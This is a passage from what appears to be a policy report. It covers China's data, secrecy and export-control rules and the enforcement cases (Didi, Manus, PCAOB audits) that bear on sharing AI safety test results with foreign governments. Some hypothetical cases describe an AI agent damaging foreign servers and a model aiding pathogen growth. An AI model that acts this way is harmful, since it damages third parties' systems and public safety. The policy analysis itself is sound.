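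If the company then withholds the logs, the regulator may draw its own conclusions about what they contain. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash* describes how the Commission did this in trade cases from about 2010, when Chinese banks withheld loan files because of confidentiality rules. In a case about coated paper, the Commission used much higher foreign interest rates in place of the missing figures and concluded the loans were subsidies. Chinese companies challenged the decision in court and lost. An AI regulator taking the same approach could assume the agent had also attacked other servers, and the only records that could disprove this would still be in China.

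## Controls on exporting AI technology

A test report that complies with the data rules may still need an export licence, because it can contain technology as well as data. China controls technology exports through two systems, both run mainly by the commerce ministry. The export catalogue lists civilian technology that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military items, nuclear items, and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

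### Documents, conversations and visits under the two regimes

Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law empowers the commerce ministry and other departments to draw up the catalogue, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A separate State Council regulation sets out how officials review applications. It defines a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The definition includes technical secrets and technical services, so a company can export technology by emailing a manual or coaching a foreign engineer over the phone.

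A developer that sends a foreign safety institute an unpaid warning is neither trading nor investing, and could argue that the regulation does not apply. That argument is weaker for a regular testing programme, which an official could easily call technical cooperation.

An exporter of restricted technology first applies for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days. It may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party until it has the letter. It then signs a contract and applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. The whole process can therefore take nine weeks, plus the time spent on the contract.

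The Export Control Law is broader. Under Article 2, controlled items include technical documents and other data related to the items. The article also covers Chinese citizens and companies that provide a controlled item to a foreign organisation or person, even if nothing crosses the border. So an engineer who shows a controlled design to a foreign visitor in Beijing may need a licence.

The same visit would probably be lawful under the catalogue. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreign testers could work at a developer's office in Beijing and take their scores home, as long as they did not also take home listed know-how.

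The dual-use lists have mostly covered physical goods and the technology for making them, so a developer has more reason to worry about the law's catch-all clause, Article 12. It requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that the item may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The private developer in case 1 has just established that its model's answers help people grow a dangerous virus, so it would struggle to claim that it didn't know of the danger. Its best defence is that a British government institute won't use the answers to build a weapon. An unlicensed export that earns no money carries a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan.

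Article 32 also forbids people in China from giving foreigners "information related to export control" if doing so may endanger national security and interests. The phrase most naturally refers to compliance records, such as customer files that a foreign export control agency has asked for. But the law does not define the phrase, so an official could try to apply it to a report on a controlled model.

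MOFCOM can also restrict dual-use exports based on who receives them. In January 2026, it banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose use of them would help strengthen Japan's armed forces. If MOFCOM put advanced AI models on a dual-use list, it could similarly ban their export to a country's AI safety institute.

### AI in the catalogue before 2026

The ministries first added significant AI entries to the catalogue in August 2020, restricting exports of technology that recommends content to users based on their data, as well as speech recognition and other AI interface technology. The American government was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose appeal depends on its recommendation algorithm, and the new restrictions gave Beijing a say in the sale.

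The ministries kept these restrictions when they revised the catalogue again in December 2023. The July 2025 revision did not change the AI entries. It added battery cathode technology, removed three entries and modified one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the battery controls as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in that field, in the introduction to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

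None of these entries mentioned large models or their weights. A lawyer might have read the entry on AI interfaces broadly enough to cover a chatbot, but Chinese companies still published the weights of many large models.

### The consultations of 2026

Officials began preparing a much longer list of AI technologies in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The officials' summer talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered more than access to models. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an incident monitor entry, lists key training data among the things that might be controlled.

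Officials also asked companies whether foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Another proposal would have tightened control over foreign takeovers of Chinese firms, especially those that build AI agents.

For foreign testers, the most important question was whether the controls would apply to models already available abroad. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reported in July that this was still unclear. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* doubted that Chinese open models would disappear, but advised foreign companies to stop assuming that every future model would have downloadable weights.

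The companies seem to have had some influence. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry advanced, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The ministry has said it also consulted research institutes and industry bodies, but it did not mention foreign testers or AI safety institutes. None of the exemptions it described is specifically for safety testing.

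### Announcement No. 48

The ministries published their draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. MOFCOM listed 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

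The numerical limits for models and agents are in an annex, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, summarised for a Chinese news magazine. The entries that matter most for risk information are these:

| Technology | Proposed control | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data and then offered as a service | Prohibited | Any size |
| Large models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Restricted | Any size |
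| Weights, code and training know-how of other large models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Agents made only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance |
| Other advanced agents | Restricted | Limits for planning, teamwork or tool use |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | None reported |
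| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Restricted | None reported |

A model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the third row. The first test sets the same computation threshold as the Californian and New York laws on reporting incidents. A developer can check the second by counting the model's weights, also called parameters. The top-ten test is less predictable, because a model's rank depends on which ranking an official consults and can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

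The two entries on training data could cover much smaller models, and companies often cannot tell whether their files count as core or important data. A developer that trained a small medical model on hospital records might learn only later that an official considered the records important data. It would then need a licence to send the weights to a foreign tester, even though the model was far below the 2-trillion limit.

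The draft sets thresholds for agents in planning, teamwork and tool use, and meeting any one of them brings an agent under the controls. An agent meets the planning threshold if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 per cent success on the steps. The teamwork threshold requires at least 60 agents that work together, finish within twice the time a single agent takes and agree at least 85 per cent of the time. The tool threshold requires an agent to handle at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90 per cent of the time and succeed equally often when combining three or more. Twenty steps is not many for a current agent, so the planning threshold could cover much ordinary commercial software.

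### What the draft leaves out

Technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means is exempt. Future open-source releases do not get this exemption but qualify for an automatic licence, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson said that a company with such a licence could export almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork.

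The difference matters because a developer would have to tell the ministry before publishing weights. That would give officials a chance to object first, even if they rarely did.

Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, would get further help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Nearly 30 countries joined at the launch, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026).

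The controls on large models do not cover selling access to a model. The Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson gave as examples access through an API (an interface that lets other software send questions to the model), apps, websites, online software services and small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad does count as an export. A developer that uses its own cloud service abroad can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk in that case fairly controllable.

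### The registration duty and the state of the draft

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register on the commerce ministry's online system before they export any of the 40 technologies. The duty includes exports that companies had started but not finished when the ministries announced it. It applies in four situations:

1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
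2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of the technology becomes a foreign party.
4. The ministry notifies a company that it must register.

The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not require the exporter to wait for approval. A developer lending unpublished weights to a foreign institute would probably have to register, since the institute would need permission to use them. A developer sending only a test result would not normally transfer ownership, grant a licence or acquire a new owner, so it would not have to register unless the ministry told it to.

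玉渊谭天 reported that by 23 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. So registration did not hold up these ordinary releases in its first week. Neither company is known to have registered the transfer of a model to a foreign safety tester, and officials might examine such a transfer more closely.

The list was still a draft when EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) described it on 29 October. Public comments closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no sign that the ministries had adopted a final version. The registration duty therefore probably still applies, while the new bans and licence requirements do not. The final limits could differ from the draft.

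### Safety and competition as motives

MOFCOM gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. The spokesperson also said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. The ministry pointed out that other large economies restrict similar technologies. It called the revision routine and denied targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

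Foreign commentators put more weight on rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the draft as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) called it China's answer to the American controls on AI chips that began in 2022. Tan saw a conflict between Beijing's desire to make other countries depend on its AI and its desire to keep the most valuable technology at home.

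Chinese supporters of the draft say much the same about competition. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defended it as a way to keep core technologies from leaving China. 玉渊谭天 expected the system to help China intercept harmful transfers and gain more influence over international rules. 荣 wrote that Chinese AI governance had entered a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first, and linked this change to the attempted sale of the agent company Manus to Meta.

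The draft supports both readings. The ban on technology for generating malicious code is easy to justify on safety grounds, but the top-ten test is harder to justify that way because it ranks models against their competitors, and a model in the top ten need not be dangerous. Fear of AI attacks also does not explain why the same announcement covers 12 solar technologies. The ministry's claim to treat all countries alike is hard to reconcile with the extra help it offers to members of an organisation that China founded.

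The motive for export controls could affect how officials treat a foreign safety institute. Officials worried mainly about cyberattacks might welcome outside testing of a dangerous model, but those worried about losing a technical lead would see the institute as part of a rival government and might refuse it a licence however good its security was.

### What a foreign evaluator could receive

An outside evaluator may want anything from a single score to a full copy of the model. The draft treats these very differently.

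| What the evaluator receives | Position under the draft | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Not restricted | A long report may reveal how the model works |
| Test method | Mostly not restricted | The method may include agent software or hacking tools |
| Access over an interface | Excluded for restricted models | The exclusion may not cover prohibited models |
| Unpublished weights | Licence needed if the model meets any of the tests | Testing might qualify for an automatic licence |
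| Published weights | Exempt | Unpublished versions remain controlled |

Results are the easiest to share. Reporting that a model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks does not let anyone build or run the model. The ministry has also said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, and a score is even further from the technology than a product is. The rules on secrets, important data and foreign authorities still apply to results.

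Most test methods consist of questions, marking rules and settings, and the reported entries include none of these. But testers often connect a model to software that lets it plan, use tools and try again after a failure. If that software meets one of the limits for agents, the developer would need a licence to send it abroad. The foreign institute could use its own software instead, but it might then fail to reproduce the result.

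Cyber tests raise the hardest problem. The state-backed laboratory in case 3 would need a licence to give a foreign institute its system for finding software flaws. If the system also generated malicious code that changes its form to avoid detection, the laboratory could not get a licence. Publishing a scientific paper is legally safer, because publishing is not obviously trade, investment or technical cooperation, and technology already published in papers is exempt. But the ministry has not explained how it would treat the first paper to disclose a restricted technology in enough detail for others to copy it.

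The biomedical part of the draft offers automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology needed in a public health emergency or for humanitarian relief. A similar exception would help in an AI emergency, but the spokesperson's list of automatic licences for AI does not include one. Even the biomedical exception might not help the developer in case 1, because it covers only restricted technology and the ministry plans to prohibit some technology concerning pathogens.

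### Interface access and its limits

The draft would probably let developers give people abroad interface access to most models. A developer could keep an unreleased model's weights in China and give the UK AI Security Institute an account, which the institute could use from London to test the model for dangerous capabilities. The ministry's examples are commercial services, but nothing in them suggests that a free account for a government would count as a technology export.

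MOFCOM's spokesperson applied the exclusion specifically to restricted models and did not mention models trained on core data, which would be in the prohibited class. Those are probably the models foreign governments know least about. A cautious company would keep them off any foreign interface until the ministry clarified whether the exclusion covers them.

An evaluator also learns less through an interface. It cannot examine the model's internal workings or confirm that the version it tests is the one the company will release. It may not be able to retrain the model to see how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards. The developer can also read the test questions, so a government institute may not want to show a Chinese company its best tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons.

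Testers who have the weights can do all this in private. 玉渊谭天 defended Chinese policy by arguing that testing a model requires far less computing power than training it, and that open weights let research institutes and even government departments reproduce safety problems. The argument is sound for published models, and it is also a reason to give foreign testers the weights of unpublished ones, which the draft would make harder.

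The rule on overseas clouds may offer developers a compromise. A company could install an unreleased model on its own servers in, say, Singapore under an automatic licence and let foreign testers work on it there. It could give them more access than the public gets, such as to a version without safeguards, while keeping the only copy. The ministry might withdraw the automatic licence if testers could download the weights, because the company would no longer control the model.

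Sending weights secretly through a foreign subsidiary would be much riskier. Tan reported that rules in force since 1 July let Beijing block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology and reverse completed deals. The authorities have also invited the public to report companies that try to evade export controls by routing technology through third countries.

### Kimi K3 before and after release

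Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 40 per cent above the draft's limit, so the model's weights, code and training know-how would be restricted regardless of its training computation or global rank. Moonshot has already published the weights, so the exemption for public technology applies. If the draft had been in force a month before the release, however, the exemption would not yet have applied, and the draft would have restricted Moonshot from sharing the weights, code or know-how with a foreign AI safety institute for testing.

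Without an export licence, Moonshot could have sent the institute its own test scores and given it access to the model over an interface. It would have needed an ordinary licence to send the weights, unless the ministry accepted the testing as joint research. The letter of intent alone can take 30 working days, and a month has about 21, so the model could easily have been public before the institute was allowed to receive a private copy.

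Publishing the weights would have qualified for an automatic licence. The draft thus makes it easier to release a powerful model to the whole world than to let one foreign government examine it first. This is odd for a policy meant to prevent misuse, because the institute might find a danger that Moonshot had missed, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The ministries could fix this by making pre-release safety testing eligible for an automatic licence too.

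Under the current interim rules, Moonshot would have to register the transfer but would not have to wait for a licence. Once registered, it could send the weights if the data and secrecy rules allowed it.

After the release, any foreign government can download Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help, but running it is expensive. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and anyone testing the model needs enough specialised chips to hold them all in memory. A well-funded institute can manage this, but a small university laboratory may have to rent access.

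The same exemption covers the open versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten, according to 荣. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but Baidu has not published its weights, so foreign testers would have to use an interface or wait for a licence.

Publication exempts only the published material from export controls. If Moonshot withheld its training code, an earlier version of the model without safeguards, or a stronger successor, those would remain restricted. An institute investigating an accident might need such material to find out, for example, whether a dangerous ability appeared before or after safety training. Even after extensive tests of the public model, it could still depend on Moonshot and the commerce ministry for the answer.

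## How the rules have been enforced, and when they were lifted

There is no publicly reported case of Chinese authorities punishing anyone for giving AI risk information to a foreign government. The closest cases involve a ride-hailing company, an AI start-up that Meta tried to buy, several consultancies, and the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In the first two, officials used national security review, which does not require the information to be secret.

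### National security review

China has separate reviews for data, networks and foreign investment.

| Review | What can trigger it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data security review, under Article 24 of the Data Security Law | Data handling that affects or may affect national security | The article names no body |
| Cybersecurity review | Purchases for critical infrastructure, or data handling by online platforms, that may affect national security; a foreign listing by a platform with over 1 million users' personal information | An office within the Cyberspace Administration, with approval from the Party's cyberspace commission for reviews that officials start themselves |
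| Foreign investment review | Any investment in the military sector; foreign control of a business in fields such as key technologies | An office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency |

The Data Security Law counts transmitting, providing and disclosing data as ways of handling it, so in principle the authorities could open a review under Article 24 over a single report emailed to a foreign AI safety institute. The article sets out no procedure, but the Cybersecurity Review Measures, whose revised version took effect in February 2022, provide one for online platforms.

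The Cyberspace Administration issued the measures with 12 other bodies, including the state security ministry and the secrecy administration, and any of them can prompt a review. In difficult cases, officials hold a special review, which normally takes 90 working days and can take longer. During the review, the company must take whatever precautions the reviewers require, so a review can stop a transfer long before officials decide whether it is dangerous.

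A company has almost no remedy after a decision. Article 24 makes data security decisions final, and the cybersecurity measures contain no appeal procedure. For foreign investment, Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains that Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law excludes both administrative reconsideration and lawsuits. An investor therefore has its best chance of influencing the result before the decision, when it can consult the office ahead of the review, change its plan during the review or accept conditions.

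### Didi's listing and its fine

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. A Didi vice president denied online rumours that the company had given its data to the United States.

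When it opened its review of Didi, the regulator cited the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the review measures then in force. Those measures dealt with purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and did not clearly cover a share listing. About a week after opening the review, officials published a draft that did cover foreign listings. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022.

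In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. It published detailed findings about personal information, including that Didi had collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones. It also said Didi's data handling had seriously endangered national security, but withheld the details on national security grounds.

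Nobody has shown that Didi improperly gave anything to a foreign government, so the case is weak evidence about the penalty for sharing. It does show that officials will act on the risk of a foreign government obtaining data, perhaps before the written rules clearly cover the situation. An AI developer planning a foreign listing would have to consider the risk of such action as well as the rules on particular files.

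### Manus and the order to undo its sale

Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, an AI agent. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and in December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 27 April 2026 the foreign investment review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

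China's order to unwind Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first under the 2021 investment review measures to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) says it was probably also the first publicly reported ban under those measures on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

Officials cited little legal basis for ordering the Manus acquisition revoked. In its English wording, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) says the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations", but does not name any. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name Meta either. Lawyers inferred that the investment review measures applied because the office that runs those reviews had issued the order.

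In January the commerce ministry had said it would check the deal against the rules on export control, technology trade, data transfers, outbound investment and cross-border acquisitions. Chambers identified no public finding that Manus had broken any of them. O'Melveny suggested that officials chose investment review because the technology and data rules do not let them reverse a change of ownership, and a merger review would have required them to publish their reasons.

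Officials first acted against Manus's founders, calling them to Beijing for meetings in March and then barring them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data from its months under Meta.

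The Manus case was about who owned a company, and an unpaid warning to a foreign government would not trigger an investment review. But the case makes moving abroad a less reliable way around the other rules. A developer that moves to Singapore may still have founders, relatives or former colleagues in China, and officials may treat a model that began there as Chinese. In a commentary translated as *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, the state-linked account 玉渊谭天 argued that the decision did not ban AI companies from going abroad. Even so, a founder who had read about the travel ban would probably ask Beijing before giving an unreleased model to American testers.

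### Raids, databases and information that nobody had marked

In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that does background checks on companies and business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. In July the city's statistics bureau fined Mintz about 10.7 million yuan, including confiscated income, for carrying out 37 surveys for foreign clients without approval. The published penalty was based on statistics rules and did not mention state secrets. The authorities did not release the employees until March 2025.

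In May 2023, state security officers raided several offices of Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts for paid conversations. The state broadcaster reported that foreign clients had used Capvision to obtain sensitive information, and that one of its experts, a senior researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison for supplying state secrets and intelligence. Officials evidently did not need the broader wording of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which only took effect that July.

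The authorities said that some of Capvision's material was secret, so the raids alone do not prove that sharing unmarked information is dangerous. Three other prosecutions are better evidence on that question.

Xue Feng, an American geologist, arranged the purchase of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells for his employer. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for offences involving state secrets. His defenders said officials had classified the data only after the purchase. His case gives the private developer in case 1 reason to take seriously the risk that information will be classified later.

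In 2022, a Chinese court sentenced the British consultant Ian Stones to five years in prison for buying intelligence and unlawfully supplying it to foreign parties. The Chinese government has not published the information involved, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was.

In April 2022, the state broadcaster reported that a Shanghai technology company had collected railway radio signals for a foreign client, sending 500 gigabytes in a month. The company's lawyer had warned that the data might harm national security, but the project went ahead. Officials arrested employees after the secrecy administration determined that the data were intelligence, even though the company had recorded the signals itself and nobody had marked them secret.

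The railway case is the closest of these to an AI evaluation, because it involved technical measurements by a private firm. An official could describe a log of how a model attacks a power grid in similar terms. But the railway company collected data for a paying client whose purpose it did not know, whereas the developer in case 1 would be sending a safety warning to a named government institute. That ought to help the developer with a prosecutor, although the offence of supplying intelligence does not require payment or a bad motive.

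The authorities have also limited foreign access to information that was already on sale. In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. The agency said CNKI held important data from fields such as defence and health, and sensitive information about major scientific results. From April 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing the rules on security assessments for data exports.

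Wind, a financial data provider, also restricted what foreign customers could see. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tank studies based on open Chinese sources, some of them about military uses of AI, had helped prompt the restrictions. Chinese researchers had lawfully published much of the material in these databases. Officials may treat public information as sensitive when foreigners can search it in bulk. This is directly relevant to any plan to give another government a collection of AI incident records. However, the restrictions could not remove copies that foreign libraries already held, and a single published safety paper would be much harder to withdraw than access to a database.

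### Fifteen years of refusal over audit papers

The dispute over audit papers is the best-documented case of a foreign regulator obtaining records that Chinese authorities had long withheld. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Inspectors need the auditors' working papers, the notes and evidence behind an audit opinion, and for Chinese companies most of those papers were in China.

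The American board had sought access since 2007. In 2009 Chinese regulators issued rules on secrecy and archives in overseas listings, which required working papers created in China to stay there. Companies needed approval to give state secrets to a foreign regulator, and the secrecy authorities decided unclear cases. The law firm Han Kun explained that the rules also gave Chinese officials the leading role in any inspection in China.

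When the US SEC investigated possible fraud at Chinese companies, the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers refused to hand over their papers. According to Ropes & Gray's *US Administrative Law Judge Suspends Chinese Affiliates of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2014), the affiliates argued that complying might violate China's state secrets law and expose their staff to severe criminal penalties.

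The four firms had asked the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) for permission. The CSRC told them more than once not to give documents directly to American regulators, and it threatened auditors with "personal" consequences if they did. In January 2014 an American administrative judge ruled that the firms had wilfully broken US law and suspended them from SEC work for six months. He had little sympathy for their dilemma, because they had taken on American-listed clients knowing that they might be unable to cooperate.

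The suspension never took effect. In May 2013, US and Chinese regulators had signed a memorandum under which the CSRC would pass on documents that contained no state secrets, and documents began to arrive while the case continued. The firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, as Fox Business' *Chinese affiliates of 'Big Four' accounting firms settle with SEC* reported. The SEC acknowledged substantial progress in obtaining documents and kept the right to restart the case if they stopped coming.

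Regular inspections remained blocked. In 2016 the PCAOB began a trial inspection of one Chinese firm but could not finish it, because Chinese authorities withheld or blacked out information. According to the board's report, quoted in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021), the authorities insisted on reviewing papers before the Americans saw them.

American officials doubted that secrecy was the real problem. YJ Fischer, who then headed the SEC's international office, said in May 2022 that national security information should not be in an auditor's files, and that more than 50 other jurisdictions had allowed full inspections. Her argument is persuasive for a noodle company's accounts but weaker for those of a state oil company, whose contracts and reserves Chinese officials could more plausibly consider sensitive.

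### The delisting law and the 2022 agreement

In December 2020 the United States adopted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspections of the company's auditor for three consecutive years. This penalty would limit China's access to American capital, whereas the 2014 ruling had punished only the accounting firms.

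The PCAOB (2021) determined in December 2021 that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Those firms audited 191 listed companies worth about $1.9 trillion. By August 2022 the SEC had put 159 companies on its final list for a possible ban, and Congress was considering shortening the period before a ban to two years.

In April 2022 the CSRC began helping with American requests for documents and published draft rules that dropped the demand for Chinese-led inspections. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. *Time Running Out Under the HFCAA* (Posner 2022) had described Fischer's suggestion that Beijing withdraw companies it thought too sensitive and let the others comply. The five departures fit that suggestion, although the companies cited costs and low trading volumes.

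On 26 August the CSRC, the Chinese finance ministry and the PCAOB signed an agreement. Han Kun compared the two sides' statements and found that they described the agreement rather differently.

| Issue | Chinese description | American description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms | The sides discuss inspection plans in advance | The PCAOB alone chooses the firms and audits |
| Papers | The Americans obtain them through Chinese regulators | Inspectors see complete papers without redactions |
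| Interviews | Chinese officials take part and assist | Inspectors have direct access to staff |
| Personal and other restricted data | A special procedure protects them | Inspectors view them under special conditions, but may keep what they need and pass it to the SEC |

The descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because Chinese regulators could hand over every page and still say that the papers had gone through them. The agreement also formally applied in both directions, according to the CSRC's account in the Xinmin Evening News (2022), so Beijing could present it as cooperation between equals.

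### The inspections in Hong Kong

More than 30 American inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September 2022. They examined KPMG's mainland firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and chose eight audits to review, including those of large state-owned companies and others that Chinese authorities had previously treated as sensitive. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reported that Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing and transferred two large batches of documents by the agreed deadlines, and that the CSRC arranged for witnesses to testify.

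In December the board withdrew its finding against China, which reset the countdown to delisting. Later that month, Congress shortened the countdown to two years. SEC commissioner Lizárraga (2022), in *Statement On PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms*, welcomed the access but complained that it had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

The inspection reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. That November the PCAOB fined the PricewaterhouseCoopers firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had cheated on internal training tests.

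China changed its rules only after the first inspections. Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023) reports that the CSRC, the finance ministry, the secrecy administration and the archives administration replaced the 2009 rules in February 2023, effective 31 March. Officials explaining the revision acknowledged that the old rules no longer suited cooperation between regulators.

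Under the new rules, foreign regulators must work through the cooperation mechanism, and companies need consent from the CSRC or another responsible department before handing over papers. Sharing state secrets still requires separate approval. The rules kept the general ban but created a regular procedure for lifting it. The state secrets law did not change, so officials could have permitted the inspections before the new rules.

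### Could the same arrangement work for AI records?

The agreement between governments removed the auditors' main problem. Before 2022, an accountant risked prison in China for obeying the SEC, and risked losing the right to work for American-listed clients for obeying the CSRC. After the agreement, accountants could comply with both by handing papers to the Chinese regulator. The same arrangement would help the company in case 2, whose AI agent damaged foreign servers. The Cyberspace Administration could pass the company's logs to the foreign regulator and let investigators view users' personal information but not freely copy it.

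However, a Chinese agency acting as intermediary sees everything first and can delay or remove material. The Americans overcame this partly because they knew what to ask for. Every audit produces working papers, and an inspector can tell when some are missing. A foreign AI safety institute may not know that a test has found a dangerous capability, and it would struggle to notice if the Chinese agency sent only the reassuring parts of a test report.

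The largest difference is the consequence of refusing. The delisting law threatened companies worth well over $1 trillion with delisting on a fixed date that Chinese officials could not postpone. No government has made a comparable threat over AI incident records. The EU could fine a Chinese developer or restrict its model, but a company with few paying customers in Europe may accept that, much as DeepSeek did with the Italian data regulator. A threat is even less useful in case 1, where the foreign government does not know there is a pathogen report to demand.

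The governments took about 20 months after the delisting law took effect to reach an agreement, and the first inspections ended in November 2022, less than three months after the signing. Such a delay is tolerable when the inspections cover old accounts, but an agreement on AI accidents would have to be in place before an accident happened.

China also reduced its exposure after granting access. In February 2023 the authorities reportedly told state-owned companies to stop using the four big international accounting networks, according to Caproasia's *China Authorities Reported Giving Instructions to State-Owned Firms* (2023). Beijing might react similarly in AI by allowing access to commercial models while keeping its most capable ones out of any foreign market whose regulator could ask about them.

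### Why so few cases are visible

The lack of AI cases is weak evidence of how officials would treat one. Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in private, and in the Stones case the public learned of the conviction more than a year after the sentence. The authorities often publicise cases to deter others, as they clearly did with the broadcast about Capvision. The known convictions therefore probably overrepresent espionage and paid information gathering.

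Outsiders would also rarely learn that permission had been given. If a Chinese ministry has ever let a developer send a test report to a foreign institute, neither side had much reason to announce it. The audit papers case became public knowledge because American law required the PCAOB to publish a formal finding, and because investors stood to lose money. An AI safety institute has no duty to publish such a finding, and its Chinese contacts would usually prefer to keep the exchange private.

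Officials can also prevent disclosures without punishing anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. Outsiders who count only judgments and fines will miss this kind of advice.

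## Secrecy about epidemics in SARS and COVID-19

Twice this century, people in China have learned of a dangerous new disease before any foreign government did. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002, infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349 of them. Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 in December 2019. Officials held back information both times, but the state secrets law explains much more of the delay with SARS than with COVID-19.

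### The rule that made outbreaks secret

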